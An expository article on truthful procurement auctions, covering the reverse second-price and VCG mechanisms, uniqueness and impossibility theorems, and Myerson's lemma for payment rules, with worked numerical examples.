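# Designing procurement auctions in which suppliers report their true costs: the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism and Myerson's optimal auction

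## The buyer's problem and the terms needed to state it

In a procurement auction, a buyer uses competing offers from suppliers to decide who gets a contract and at what price. Governments award contracts this way, and firms use such auctions to buy inputs and to subcontract. These auctions are difficult to design because each supplier knows its own cost and the buyer does not. Economists treat this as a problem in mechanism design, the part of game theory concerned with choosing rules for self-interested people who hold private information. They developed much of the theory for a seller facing several buyers, but it also applies to procurement. As Klemperer noted in his survey *Auction Theory* (1999), there is no formal distinction between an auction whose bidders have values and one whose bidders have costs.

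Suppose a buyer needs a road resurfaced and can choose among three suppliers, whose costs are £60,000, £75,000 and £90,000. A supplier's cost is the least payment it would accept, and the buyer does not know these costs. The buyer could ask each supplier for its cost, choose the lowest answer and pay that amount. If all three answered honestly, it would pay £60,000. But an honest supplier gains nothing whether it wins or loses, so it would do better with any inflated answer that still had some chance of winning.

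How much a supplier inflates its cost depends on what it believes about the others. Suppose each supplier thinks a rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the supplier with cost 60 reports $r$ and its two rivals report honestly, it wins with probability $((100-r)/100)^2$ and gains $r-60$ when it does. Its expected gain is largest at $r = 73.3$. But the rivals will inflate their costs too. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* solved the selling version of this game in 1961. With $N$ bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, each bids the fraction $(N-1)/N$ of its value. In the buying version with three suppliers, a supplier with true cost $c$ reports $100/3 + (2/3)c$. The buyer receives reports of 73.3, 83.3 and 93.3, and pays 73.3 for a job that costs 60.

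In that calculation the lowest-cost supplier still wins, because every supplier inflates its cost by the same formula. Vickrey found that the lowest-cost supplier may lose once bidders expect different costs from different rivals. For example, a supplier with a true cost of 60 that expects weak competition might bid 85 and lose to a rival that bids 80 with a true cost of 75. The buyer then overpays and also hires the higher-cost supplier.

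Inflated answers can prevent a trade. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considered an object worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 20 or 100 to the only potential buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between them. A seller with value 0 who answers truthfully sells at 10 or 50, for an average gain of 30. If the seller claims 80 instead, the object sells only half the time, but at 90, for an average gain of 45. The seller therefore lies, and when the buyer's value is 20, a trade that would have benefited both doesn't happen.

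### Costs, reports and truthfulness

Let the suppliers be $1, \dots, n$, and let $c_i$ be supplier $i$'s cost. Suppliers have **quasi-linear preferences** if each one's gain is the money it receives minus its cost, so that a pound is worth the same to it whatever else happens. This excludes a supplier that is close to bankruptcy or would give up some average profit for a safer contract. The assumption matters because the mechanisms in this field use money to cancel the temptation to misreport. Without it, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) contains a negative result, proved by Gibbard and Satterthwaite in the 1970s, that in quite general settings the only procedure in which honesty is always the best policy is dictatorship, where one person chosen beforehand always gets their favourite outcome.

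Costs are **private** if each supplier knows its own and would not revise it after learning a rival's. Road contractors who are unsure how hard the ground is do not have private costs, because a high estimate from one gives the others reason to raise theirs. Costs are **independent** if knowing one supplier's cost does not help to predict another's. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) called independence a strong assumption. He also assumed that the auctioneer and the bidders agree on the probability distribution from which each bidder's private number is drawn.

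In a **direct mechanism**, suppliers report their costs simultaneously and in confidence, and fixed rules turn the reports $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ into purchases and payments. The **selection rule** $q_i(r)$ gives the probability that supplier $i$ does the job (or, in later problems, how much it supplies), and $p_i(r)$ is the payment it receives. Its gain is therefore $p_i(r) - c_i\,q_i(r)$. Choosing the supplier that reports the lowest cost and paying it that amount is also a direct mechanism, but a bad one, because suppliers can gain by overstating their costs.

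A mechanism is **dominant-strategy truthful** if reporting the true cost is at least as good as any other report, whatever the other suppliers report. With $r_{-i}$ standing for the others' reports, the condition is

$$p_i(c_i, r_{-i}) - c_i\,q_i(c_i, r_{-i}) \;\ge\; p_i(r_i, r_{-i}) - c_i\,q_i(r_i, r_{-i})$$

for every supplier $i$, every true cost $c_i$, every alternative report $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$. It is **Bayesian truthful** if the same inequality holds on average over the other suppliers' costs, provided those suppliers report truthfully and everyone knows the cost distributions.

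A repaired version of the mediator's plan, also from Myerson's lecture, shows the difference between the two conditions. When both sides are eager to trade (values 0 and 100), they always trade, at 50. When only one side is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at 20 if the seller is eager and 80 if the buyer is. An eager seller expects 33.3 from honesty and the same from claiming a value of 80, so the plan is Bayesian truthful. But if this seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported 100, honesty brings 50, while claiming a value of 80 brings an expected 5/6 of 80, or 66.7. The plan therefore isn't dominant-strategy truthful, and it stops working if reports leak.

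A designer who requires only the Bayesian condition has more mechanisms to choose from, but suppliers must then form beliefs about each other. Under a dominant-strategy rule, bidders can skip researching their competitors and consider only their own figures. Vickrey considered this a notable advantage, and it might also attract more bidders.

The last requirement is that suppliers are willing to take part. A mechanism is **individually rational** if no supplier expects to lose by doing so. Without this condition the problem is trivial, because the buyer could order a supplier to resurface the road without pay.

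### The revelation principle

The revelation principle lets the buyer consider only direct mechanisms, without separately examining procedures such as a descending auction over several rounds, or sealed tenders followed by haggling with the two lowest bidders. An equilibrium of a procedure is a set of strategies from which no supplier would gain by departing alone. For any equilibrium of any procedure, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which every supplier reports truthfully, and it produces the same purchases and payments.

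The road tender illustrates Myerson's argument for this. In the pay-your-answer tender, each supplier's equilibrium strategy was to answer $100/3 + (2/3)c$. A new mechanism can ask each supplier for its cost, compute the answer it would have given in the old tender, and apply the old rules to those answers. The supplier with cost 60 reports 60, the mechanism enters 73.3 on its behalf, and it wins and receives 73.3, as before. Reporting 66 would enter 77.3 instead, but the supplier was free to answer 77.3 in the old tender and preferred 73.3. Anyone who could gain by lying to the new mechanism could have gained by "lying to himself", in Myerson's phrase, in the old one, and in an equilibrium nobody can. If the original strategies were dominant, the same reasoning shows that truthful reporting is dominant.

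The designer can therefore search only over pairs of functions $q$ and $p$ that satisfy the truthfulness and participation inequalities, instead of over every conceivable auction. This is a well-defined mathematical problem. After finding the best pair, the researcher can "translate back" to a more realistic format, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences put it.

The principle does not by itself reduce what the buyer pays. In the example, the buyer now learns the supplier's true cost, 60, but still pays 73.3, because the payment rule adds the markup that the supplier previously included in its bid. The rule also depends on the suppliers' beliefs, so a buyer who misjudges those beliefs will set the wrong payments. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of sixty years of work, stresses that the principle guarantees a truthful equilibrium but not that it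 is the only one. Suppliers might settle on another that is worse for the buyer.

### Two aims that pull apart

A buyer choosing among truthful mechanisms might want the **efficient** one, which meets the need at the lowest total production cost, whatever the buyer pays. A government that cares about its contractors' profits as much as its own budget might choose this way, since a high payment to the cheapest firm only transfers money from the government to the firm. A buyer concerned only with its own budget would want the mechanism with the lowest expected payment. The two criteria differ because only the second counts **information rent**, the payment above cost that a supplier keeps because only it knows its cost. In the pay-your-answer tender, the winner's rent was 13.3.

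The conflict is clearest with a single supplier. Suppose its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer can do the job in-house for 100. Efficiency requires the supplier to get the job every time. But if every report wins, the payment must be the same for every report, because otherwise the supplier would report whichever cost brought the highest payment. That payment has to be acceptable even to a supplier whose cost is almost 100, so the buyer pays 100 every time.

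Suppose the buyer instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 50. The supplier accepts half the time, and otherwise the buyer does the work itself for 100, so the buyer's average outlay falls from 100 to 75. The average production cost rises from 50 to 62.5, because a supplier who could do the work for 70, for example, is not hired and the buyer spends 100 instead. This is Myerson's example with the roles of buyer and seller reversed. In his version, a seller with no use for an object faces one buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 100, and the seller should refuse anything under 50 and expect 25 in revenue. To reduce the rent of low-cost suppliers, the buyer has to commit to turning away some high-cost suppliers that it would be glad to hire after the fact.

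Competition reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. With three such suppliers, a buyer that hires the cheapest and pays it the runner-up's cost spends 50 on average. Adding a price cap of 50 lowers that average to about 47, but it also shuts out all three suppliers one time in eight. If their costs are 60, 75 and 90, for example, the buyer does the road in-house for 100 when it could have had it for 75. This can happen even in the auction with the lowest expected payment, because that payment is an average over all the costs the buyer thought possible. When the buyer's beliefs about costs differ between suppliers, that auction can depart further from efficiency. Myerson showed that the best auction for a seller sometimes passes over the bidder with the highest value. Similarly, the best auction for a buyer sometimes passes over the cheapest supplier.

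*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026), a paper on purchasing data for statistical estimation, describes the theory currently used for each aim. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) framework characterises mechanisms that are efficient and truthful under quasi-linear preferences. In the road example, the buyer would pay the winner 75, the runner-up's cost. Myerson's theory gives the auction that maximises a seller's expected revenue. A buyer applies it in reverse by choosing the suppliers with the lowest virtual cost, which is the true cost plus an allowance for the rent the buyer must pay in order to buy at that cost.

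### From Vickrey to Baron and Myerson

This literature has dealt with procurement since Vickrey's 1961 paper, which opens with a public agency that must buy a commodity from suppliers who would misreport what they can supply and at what cost. The paper works out payments under which no supplier gains directly by misreporting. It later discusses sealed tenders, such as those for construction contracts, and proposes setting the price by the second-best bid. Vickrey also found that the agency's aims of allocating production efficiently and limiting spending conflicted. The agency's scheme allocated production perfectly but was "far too expensive" in public funds, and every modification that made it cheaper seemed either to need outside knowledge of the right price or to bring back the incentive to misreport.

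Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, reached a similar payment rule while looking for charges that would lead people to reveal what a shared facility was worth to them. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, did so for the head of a conglomerate who depends on information from divisional managers who have reasons to distort it. Several economists independently found the revelation principle between 1973 and 1979, and Myerson applied it to auctions in 1981. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, then applied the method to a regulator facing a single firm whose costs it does not know. The regulator sets prices and subsidies as functions of the firm's cost report so that the firm never makes a loss and has no incentive to misstate its costs.

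## Selecting the cheapest suppliers and paying them by the VCG rule

In the road tender, suppliers inflated their costs because the winner's payment rose with its own reported cost. The buyer can make the payment independent of the winner's report by choosing the supplier that reports the lowest cost and paying it the second-lowest reported cost. If the suppliers report their true costs of £60,000, £75,000 and £90,000, the first wins and receives £75,000. It would have received the same amount if it had reported £40,000 or £74,000. This is the reverse second-price auction, which economists often call the reverse Vickrey auction.

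To see that honesty is a dominant strategy, take a supplier with true cost $c$ and let $m$ be the lowest report among its rivals. The supplier's report determines whether it wins, but if it wins, it receives $m$ whatever it reported. Suppose first that $c < m$. If the supplier reports honestly, it wins and earns a profit of $m-c$. It would earn the same profit with any other report below $m$, but with a report above $m$ it would lose the auction and earn nothing. The supplier with cost 60, for instance, would give up a profit of 15 by reporting 80.

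Now suppose $c > m$. A supplier that reports honestly loses and earns nothing. It can win only by reporting less than $m$, and then the job pays less than it costs. The supplier with cost 75 could win by reporting 55, but it would receive 60 and lose 15. If $c = m$, the supplier makes zero profit whether it wins or loses. A false report therefore never earns more than the true one, whatever the supplier believes about $m$.

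The buyer pays 75 here and paid 73.3 in the earlier tender, but with three suppliers' costs uniform between 0 and 100, both rules cost the buyer 50 on average. The runner-up's cost averages 50, and the winner of the pay-your-answer tender, whose cost averages 25, asks for an average of $100/3 + (2/3)25 = 50$. Vickrey proved this equality for bidders who all draw from the same uniform distribution. He also found that the second-price payment varies more from one auction to the next; with three bidders, its variance is three times as large. When bidders draw from different distributions, either format can be cheaper.

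Vickrey also asked whether the third-best bid would be a better price. If the buyer paid the third-lowest report, a supplier that narrowly lost to one rival would often have made a profit by winning. Each supplier would therefore report less than its cost, and would again have to guess what the others would do to decide how much less.

### The general rule

Many purchases are more complicated than one job for one winner. The buyer may want to split an order, or may need several different things at once. Let a plan $x$ specify what each supplier delivers. Supplier $i$'s true cost for its part of the plan is $c_i(x)$, which is zero if it delivers nothing, and $r_i(x)$ is the cost it reports. A report is now a whole schedule, with a figure for every part the supplier might play. The **VCG mechanism** works as follows:

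1. Among all plans that meet the need, the buyer picks the plan $x^*$ with the lowest total reported cost.
2. For each supplier $i$, the buyer computes $L_{-i}$, the lowest total reported cost of meeting the need without that supplier.
3. The buyer pays supplier $i$ the difference between $L_{-i}$ and what the other suppliers' parts of the chosen plan cost:

$$p_i = L_{-i} - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x^*).$$

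In the road auction, the cheapest plan without the winner costs 75 and the other suppliers cost nothing in the chosen plan, so the winner receives 75. For the supplier with cost 75, both terms are 60, so the payment is zero. If $L$ is the total reported cost of the chosen plan, we can also write the payment as $r_i(x^*) + (L_{-i} - L)$. Each supplier receives its reported cost plus the amount by which its presence lowers the total reported cost.

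The proof of truthfulness takes one line of algebra. Supplier $i$'s gain is its payment minus its true cost:

$$p_i - c_i(x^*) = L_{-i} - \Big[\,c_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x^*)\Big].$$

Supplier $i$ cannot affect $L_{-i}$, which the buyer computes from the other suppliers' reports. It can only affect which plan the buyer picks, and it wants the plan that makes the bracket as small as possible. The bracket is the total cost of the plan with supplier $i$'s part counted at its true cost, which is what the buyer minimises if supplier $i$ reports truthfully. After a false report, the buyer minimises a different sum, which cannot make the bracket any smaller. Reporting truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the same proof for a seller with any collection of goods.

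An honest supplier also never loses money. The buyer could have picked any plan that leaves out supplier $i$, and supplier $i$'s cost in such a plan is zero. The smallest possible bracket is therefore at most $L_{-i}$, so the gain cannot be negative. A supplier that delivers nothing is paid nothing, because the chosen plan is then also the cheapest plan without it.

The rule works only if $L_{-i}$ exists. If only one firm can provide some essential part, the buyer has to enter a fallback, such as doing the work in-house. With a single supplier and an in-house cost of 100, the formula gives a payment of 100, the same amount the buyer had to pay for an efficient outcome in the earlier example.

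The buyer may also restrict which plans are acceptable. Ausubel and Milgrom mention a limit on purchases from first-time suppliers, and a requirement that the chosen suppliers have at least twice the capacity the order needs. These restrictions don't affect the argument, as long as the buyer sets them before reading the reports and, for each supplier, there is still an acceptable plan that excludes it.

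### Buying several units

Suppose the buyer needs three identical units. Supplier A can make one for 10 and a second for 30, B can make one for 20 and a second for 40, and C can make a single unit for 35. All three report honestly. The cheapest three units cost 10, 20 and 30, so A sells two, B sells one and C sells none.

| Supplier | Units sold | Cheapest total without it | Other suppliers' part of the plan | Payment | Own cost | Gain |
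|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 + 35 + 40 = 95 | 20 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 1 | 10 + 30 + 35 = 75 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each supplier's later units cost at least as much as its earlier ones, a supplier that sells $K$ units receives the sum of the $K$ lowest offers that the buyer rejected from its rivals. A therefore receives C's 35 plus B's 40, and B receives C's 35. This shortcut fails when suppliers offer packages whose items cost less together than apart. The general formula still applies, but it can make the buyer overpay badly and reward suppliers who bid under false names.

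The buyer spends 110 in total. Paying every supplier the same price per unit looks simpler, and the natural price is 35, the lowest rejected offer. The buyer would then spend only 105 if the suppliers still reported their costs honestly.

A might not report its costs honestly. At a uniform price of 35, A gains $70 - 40 = 30$. If A hides its second unit, the buyer takes C's unit instead, the lowest rejected offer becomes B's 40, and A sells one unit for a gain of $40 - 10 = 30$, so A is indifferent. But if A's second unit cost 32, A would gain 28 by reporting honestly and 30 by hiding the unit, so it would hide it. The buyer would then get C's unit, which costs 35 to make, instead of A's, which costs 32.

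A can raise the price of its first unit by 5 by holding back its second. The VCG rule gives A this 5 even when A offers both units, paying 40 for the first and 35 for the second. Offering the second unit therefore brings A an extra 35, so A offers it whenever it costs less than that. The buyer pays 110 instead of 105 to remove A's reason to restrict supply.

If A were two separate firms with one unit each, neither would have a second sale to protect. Each would receive 35 under the VCG rule, and the total would be 105. Vickrey made the same point about bidders who want more than one unit. He wrote that combining two single-unit bidders into one introduces "a built-in collusion", and paying everyone the first rejected bid no longer guarantees honest bids.

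### Vickrey's marketing agency

This premium was the main difficulty with the public agency described at the start of Vickrey's 1961 paper. He imagined a market for a standard commodity with so few traders that each could move the price, so they would hold back and trade too little. The agency would buy from every seller and sell to every user. It could not simply calculate and announce the competitive price, because it would depend on the traders for much of the information it needed.

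Vickrey proposed instead that sellers report how much they would supply at each price and users report how much they would demand. The agency adds up the schedules, finds the price at which supply equals demand, and assigns each trader the quantity on its own schedule at that price. It then pays a seller, for its $r$th unit, the price that would have cleared the market if this seller had supplied only $r$ units. This is why A received 40 for its first unit and 35 for its second. Similarly, a user pays, for its $r$th unit, the price that would have cleared the market if this user had bought only $r$ units, which is lower than the actual market price.

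So the agency buys above the competitive price on average and sells below it, and needs public money to cover the gap. Vickrey had further objections. Large firms get a better average price than small ones (A receives 37.5 per unit and B 35), which gives firms a reason to merge, as the two halves of A would have if they were separate. He also noticed that a supplier can raise another's payment without losing anything itself. If B is confident that the buyer won't need its second unit, it can report a cost of 60 for that unit, which raises A's payment from 75 to 95. Vickrey thought this temptation was weaker, since B gains nothing directly from its false report and the buyer still picks the cheapest plan.

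A government that buys for its own use does not have to subsidise users, but it still pays suppliers the premium. Vickrey considered the method too expensive in that case as well.

### What Clarke and Groves added

Clarke applied the idea to a shared facility. The authority assigns each person a share of the cost. It calculates how large the facility would be if that share replaced the person's own report, and charges them their share of the cost of a facility that size. It then adjusts the bill for any change in size that the person's actual report causes. For each unit of change, the price is the facility's marginal cost minus what everyone else reports being willing to pay. People cannot influence the first part of their bill, which plays the same role as $L_{-i}$ in procurement. The contributions always cover the cost of the facility and usually exceed it, whereas Vickrey's agency collects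 too little.

Groves extended the scheme to almost any joint decision. In his model of a conglomerate, each manager keeps their own unit's profit and also receives the profit that head office expects the other units to make, less a fixed charge. Head office calculates those expected profits from the managers' messages and never has to check their accuracy. Groves proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and Groves and Loeb later showed that it is a dominant strategy when participants can communicate their preferences in full.

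In procurement, Groves's approach gives a whole family of payment rules:

$$p_i = h_i(r_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x^*),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the other suppliers' reports. Honesty is dominant for every choice of $h_i$, by the same proof as before. What changes is the amount of money involved. If $h_i$ is zero in the road auction, the winner does the job for nothing and each loser pays the buyer 60. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but nobody would turn up. If $h_i$ is always 100, the winner receives 100 and the two losers receive 40 each, for a total of 180. Setting $h_i = L_{-i}$ gives 75 to the winner and nothing to the losers.

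### Why the buyer has no other payment rule

Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that a buyer who dislikes the premium cannot find a rule outside this family that is always efficient and dominant-strategy truthful. Their proof assumed that participants might have any preferences, or at least any continuous ones. Real buyers know more than this. They may know, for example, that a supplier's unit costs rise with quantity, and it seemed possible that such knowledge would allow cheaper rules.

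Holmström (1979) showed in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that it usually does not. His theorem requires only that the set of possible cost functions be smoothly connected, meaning that any possible cost function can change gradually into any other, at a bounded rate, while passing only through possible cost functions. Every convex set (one that contains all weighted averages of its members) meets this requirement. The costs between 0 and 100 form a convex set, and so do all cost functions with rising unit costs.

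The road auction shows why. Suppose the lowest rival report is 75 and losers receive nothing. Every winning report must bring the same payment $P$, or the supplier would choose the report that paid best. Efficiency requires the supplier to win if its cost is below 75 and lose if its cost is above 75. If $P$ were 73, a supplier with a cost of 74 would rather lose, and if $P$ were 77, a supplier with a cost of 76 would lie in order to win. The payment must therefore be 75.

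This argument requires that costs can fall arbitrarily close to 75, both above and below. If the buyer knows that the supplier's cost is either 60 or 90, then any $P$ from 60 to 90 works, and the buyer can save 15 by paying 60 instead of 75. Holmström pointed out that uniqueness fails easily when the possible preferences are discrete in this way. He also built a less obvious exception, in which preferences vary continuously but have a kink at the point the efficient decision selects.

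Ausubel and Milgrom add the condition that losing bidders neither pay nor receive money, which leaves only the VCG payments from Groves's larger family. In procurement, this version also requires that each supplier's cost could be so high that the buyer would never choose that supplier. The VCG rule is then the only payment rule that achieves efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness while paying losers nothing. Holmström called his theorem a negative result because anyone who wants efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness must also accept the scheme's drawbacks, such as payments that don't balance.

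The buyer could instead settle for Bayesian truthfulness, but this doesn't save money on average. Ausubel and Milgrom state the theorem behind this for a seller. In the buyer's version, if costs are independent, the outcome is always efficient and losers receive nothing, then a supplier with a given cost expects the same payment as under VCG. This is why the pay-your-answer tender and the second-price auction both averaged 50.

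The remaining option is to give up efficiency. How many more rules this allows the buyer to use depends on how complicated the suppliers' preferences may be. Novikov cites a theorem by Roberts for the extreme case, where there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may value them in any way. In that case, the only rules that make honesty a dominant strategy are those that choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of valuations, after adding a fixed positive or negative amount for each outcome. The buyer has many more rules available when a supplier's cost is a single number.

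### The subsidy problem in general

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest case of Vickrey's agency, in which one seller and one buyer might trade one object. They credited Vickrey with showing that a mechanism that is efficient and makes truthfulness a dominant strategy requires an outside subsidy. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had since found that efficiency is possible without a subsidy under the Bayesian condition. But in their mechanism, some traders who already know their own preferences may expect to lose by taking part.

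Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the impossibility returns if the mechanism must also be individually rational. They assumed that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, that each has positive density throughout some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism without a subsidy is Bayesian truthful, individually rational and efficient. Manea and Maskin (2022) cite two 1979 works for similar results, one by Green and Laffont and the other by Laffont and Maskin.

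The theorem also gives the size of the subsidy. If $F$ is the distribution of the seller's cost and $G$ that of the buyer's value, an efficient mechanism needs at least

$$\int F(t)\,\big(1-G(t)\big)\,dt,$$

with $t$ running from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost. When both are uniform between 0 and 100, this comes to 16.7. Without it, the seller with the highest cost and the buyer with the lowest value would together expect to lose 16.7, so at least one of them would stay away.

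In this example, the VCG mechanism requires exactly the minimum average subsidy for efficient trade. It charges the buyer the seller's cost and pays the seller the buyer's value, so the subsidy for each trade equals the full gain from that trade. The subsidy averages 16.7, counting occasions without a trade as zero.

Without a subsidy, no mechanism can do better in this example than to arrange a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. A simple game achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller names $25$ plus two-thirds of its cost and the buyer names $8.3$ plus two-thirds of its value. They trade 28% of the time, compared with 50% under efficient trade, but the trades they miss are the less valuable ones, so the average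 gain falls only from 16.7 to 14.1.

As with Holmström's theorem, the result can fail when there are gaps in the possible costs and values. Suppose the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade with no subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite noted that this solution would no longer work if even a small density were spread over the whole intervals from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 3.

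A buyer who runs a procurement auction is in effect a trader who also pays the subsidy. In the earlier example with a single supplier, the buyer did better by offering 50 than by paying the efficient price of 100. Under the VCG rule, it could get the same result by falsely reporting an in-house cost of 50. The dominant-strategy guarantee covers only the suppliers' reports, so the buyer may still gain by misstating its own cost.

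### A current proposal: supply-chain planning

Few organisations use the VCG mechanism, partly because of collusion and suppliers' distrust of the buyer, but economists still find possible uses for it. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) applies it to a retailer and a supplier who plan deliveries together. By default the retailer orders whatever suits its own warehouses, which can be expensive for the supplier. A different plan might cost less overall, but neither side knows the other's costs.

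In the proposed system, the supplier and the retailer each provide a software agent that reports which delivery plan its side would prefer at given prices. A coordinator adjusts the prices and the plan until the agents' answers agree. The supplier then pays the retailer whatever the new plan adds to the retailer's costs, plus a fixed activity fee.

In their numerical example, 100 units go to two warehouses. The retailer would order 40 units to the first and 60 to the second, which costs it \$220 and the supplier \$610. The cheapest joint plan sends 10 to the first and 90 to the second. This raises the retailer's cost to \$250 and lowers the supplier's to \$460, so the total falls from \$830 to \$710. Without a fee, the supplier pays \$30 and keeps the entire gain of \$120, while the retailer breaks even. A fee of \$50 raises the supplier's payment to \$80 and reduces its gain to \$70.

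Because the fee is fixed, it doesn't affect which of the new plans is best. But if it exceeds \$120 here, the supplier will refuse them all and stay with the default. The retailer doesn't know this limit in advance. Bergemann and colleagues suggest trying different fees over time, which may well be the only practical approach, but a fee high enough to earn much will sometimes prevent a plan that would have saved money. The proposal is theoretical so far, with no results from real suppliers.

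The retailer could also post a menu and let the supplier choose. With the \$50 fee, it would charge \$60, \$70, \$80 or \$90 for moving 10, 20, 30 or 40 units from the first warehouse to the second. These moves would save the supplier \$50, \$100, \$150 and \$140. The supplier does best by moving 30 units, which is the cheapest joint plan, and it never has to report its costs. But it must trust that the prices reflect the retailer's true costs, and Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be less credible because the retailer both runs it and takes part in it.

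## Computing truthful payments for any selection rule

A buyer may want to depart from the efficient selection to keep several suppliers in business or to favour a firm that has delivered on time before. If each supplier's cost is a single number, such as a cost per tonne, many such selection rules are compatible with truthful reporting. Economists use Myerson's lemma to identify these rules and compute the payments for each.

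Hold the other suppliers' reports fixed and consider one supplier whose cost per unit is $c$. If it reports $r$, it sells $q(r)$ and receives $p(r)$. The quantity can also be a share of a contract or a probability of winning it. For a buyer, the lemma has two parts:

1. Payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy exist if and only if $q(r)$ never rises as $r$ rises.
2. Those payments are then, up to a constant,

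$$p(r) = r\,q(r) + \int_r^{\bar c} q(z)\,dz,$$

where $\bar c$ is the highest cost the supplier might have. The first term covers the supplier's reported cost. The second is the area under the quantity curve to the right of the report, which is the supplier's information rent. Myerson proved the result in 1981 for a seller's auction, averaging over what each bidder believes about the others. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, gave the version for costs and dominant strategies.

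### Why the quantity must not rise

Suppose a buyer distrusts very low bids and rejects any bid more than 20% below the average. With reports of 40, 75 and 80, the average is 65 and the cut-off is 52, so the buyer rejects the lowest bid. If that supplier reports 60 instead, the cut-off is 57.3 and it wins. No payments can make suppliers report honestly under this rule. Winning would have to pay at least 60 more than losing for a supplier with cost 60 to report honestly, but at most 40 more for a supplier with cost 40 to do so.

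The general proof compares two possible costs, $a < b$. A supplier with cost $a$ must not gain by reporting $b$, and a supplier with cost $b$ must not gain by reporting $a$:

$$p(a) - a\,q(a) \ge p(b) - a\,q(b), \qquad p(b) - b\,q(b) \ge p(a) - b\,q(a).$$

Together these give

$$a\,[q(a)-q(b)] \;\le\; p(a)-p(b) \;\le\; b\,[q(a)-q(b)].$$

Since $b$ is larger than $a$, this is possible only if $q(a) \ge q(b)$.

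### Why the payments are fixed

The same two inequalities determine the payments. Let $u(c) = p(c) - c\,q(c)$ be the gain of an honest supplier with cost $c$. In terms of gains, the inequalities become

$$(b-a)\,q(b) \;\le\; u(a)-u(b) \;\le\; (b-a)\,q(a).$$

The left inequality holds because a supplier with cost $a$ could claim to have cost $b$. It would then earn what a supplier with cost $b$ earns, plus a saving of $b-a$ on each of the $q(b)$ units.

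Now divide the range from $c$ to $\bar c$ into short steps of width $h$ and add up the inequalities for all the steps. The left sides add up to the area of a staircase just below the quantity curve, and the right sides to the area of a staircase just above it. The two areas differ by $h\,[q(c)-q(\bar c)]$, which shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The total change in gain must therefore equal the area under the curve:

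$$u(c) = u(\bar c) + \int_c^{\bar c} q(z)\,dz.$$

Adding back the production cost $c\,q(c)$ gives the payment formula. The constant $u(\bar c)$ is the gain of a supplier with the highest possible cost. The buyer normally sets it to zero, the lowest value at which that supplier is willing to take part.

Myerson's staircase argument doesn't need a derivative, but some other proofs of the formula differentiate the quantity curve, which can fail when the curve has jumps. In an all-or-nothing auction that a supplier wins with any report below 75, the derivative of $q$ is zero everywhere except at 75, where it doesn't exist. A payment computed by integrating that derivative would be zero instead of 75. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, found gaps of this kind in several standard presentations, including the one by Archer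 and Tardos. The result was correct, and they supplied a full proof.

It remains to show that these payments work whenever $q$ never rises. Suppose a supplier with cost $c$ reports a higher number $r$. Compared with an honest report, it loses

$$\int_c^r q(z)\,dz - (r-c)\,q(r).$$

This can't be negative, because $q(z)$ is at least $q(r)$ at every $z$ below $r$. If the supplier reports a number below its true cost instead, it loses $(c-r)\,q(r) - \int_r^c q(z)\,dz$, which can't be negative either, because $q(z)$ is at most $q(r)$ at every $z$ above $r$.

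### All-or-nothing awards

When one supplier gets the whole job, the quantity curve equals 1 up to some threshold $t$ and 0 above it. A winner that reports $r$ therefore receives $r + (t-r) = t$, whatever it reported, and a loser receives nothing. The amount $t$ is the **threshold payment**, the highest cost the winner could have reported and still won.

If the lowest report wins, the threshold is the second-lowest report, as in the reverse second-price auction. Other selection rules have other thresholds. Suppose a council prefers a local firm unless an outside firm is more than £5,000 cheaper. If the local firm reports £60,000 and its only rival, an outside firm, reports £75,000, the local firm could have won with any report up to £80,000, so it receives £80,000. If the local firm reports £75,000 and the outside firm £60,000, the outside firm wins and receives £70,000.

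*From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) uses a consequence of this formula to design purchases within a fixed budget. If a supplier would lose by reporting some cost, no other report can earn it a payment above that cost. The buyer can therefore cap a supplier's payment at a chosen amount by making sure the supplier loses if it reports any higher cost.

### Splitting an award

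Buyers sometimes divide a contract so that the losing suppliers will come back. *Split Award Auctions for Supplier Retention* describes an electronics manufacturer that typically kept two to four approved suppliers for a standard component. Approving a supplier required factory audits and product tests. Suppliers that won little business sometimes left, including one that moved from the PC industry to defence contracting. In the paper's model, the buyer weighs the higher price of a split award against the cost of approving replacements. More expensive approvals don't always lead to more splitting, because the buyer may respond by keeping fewer suppliers.

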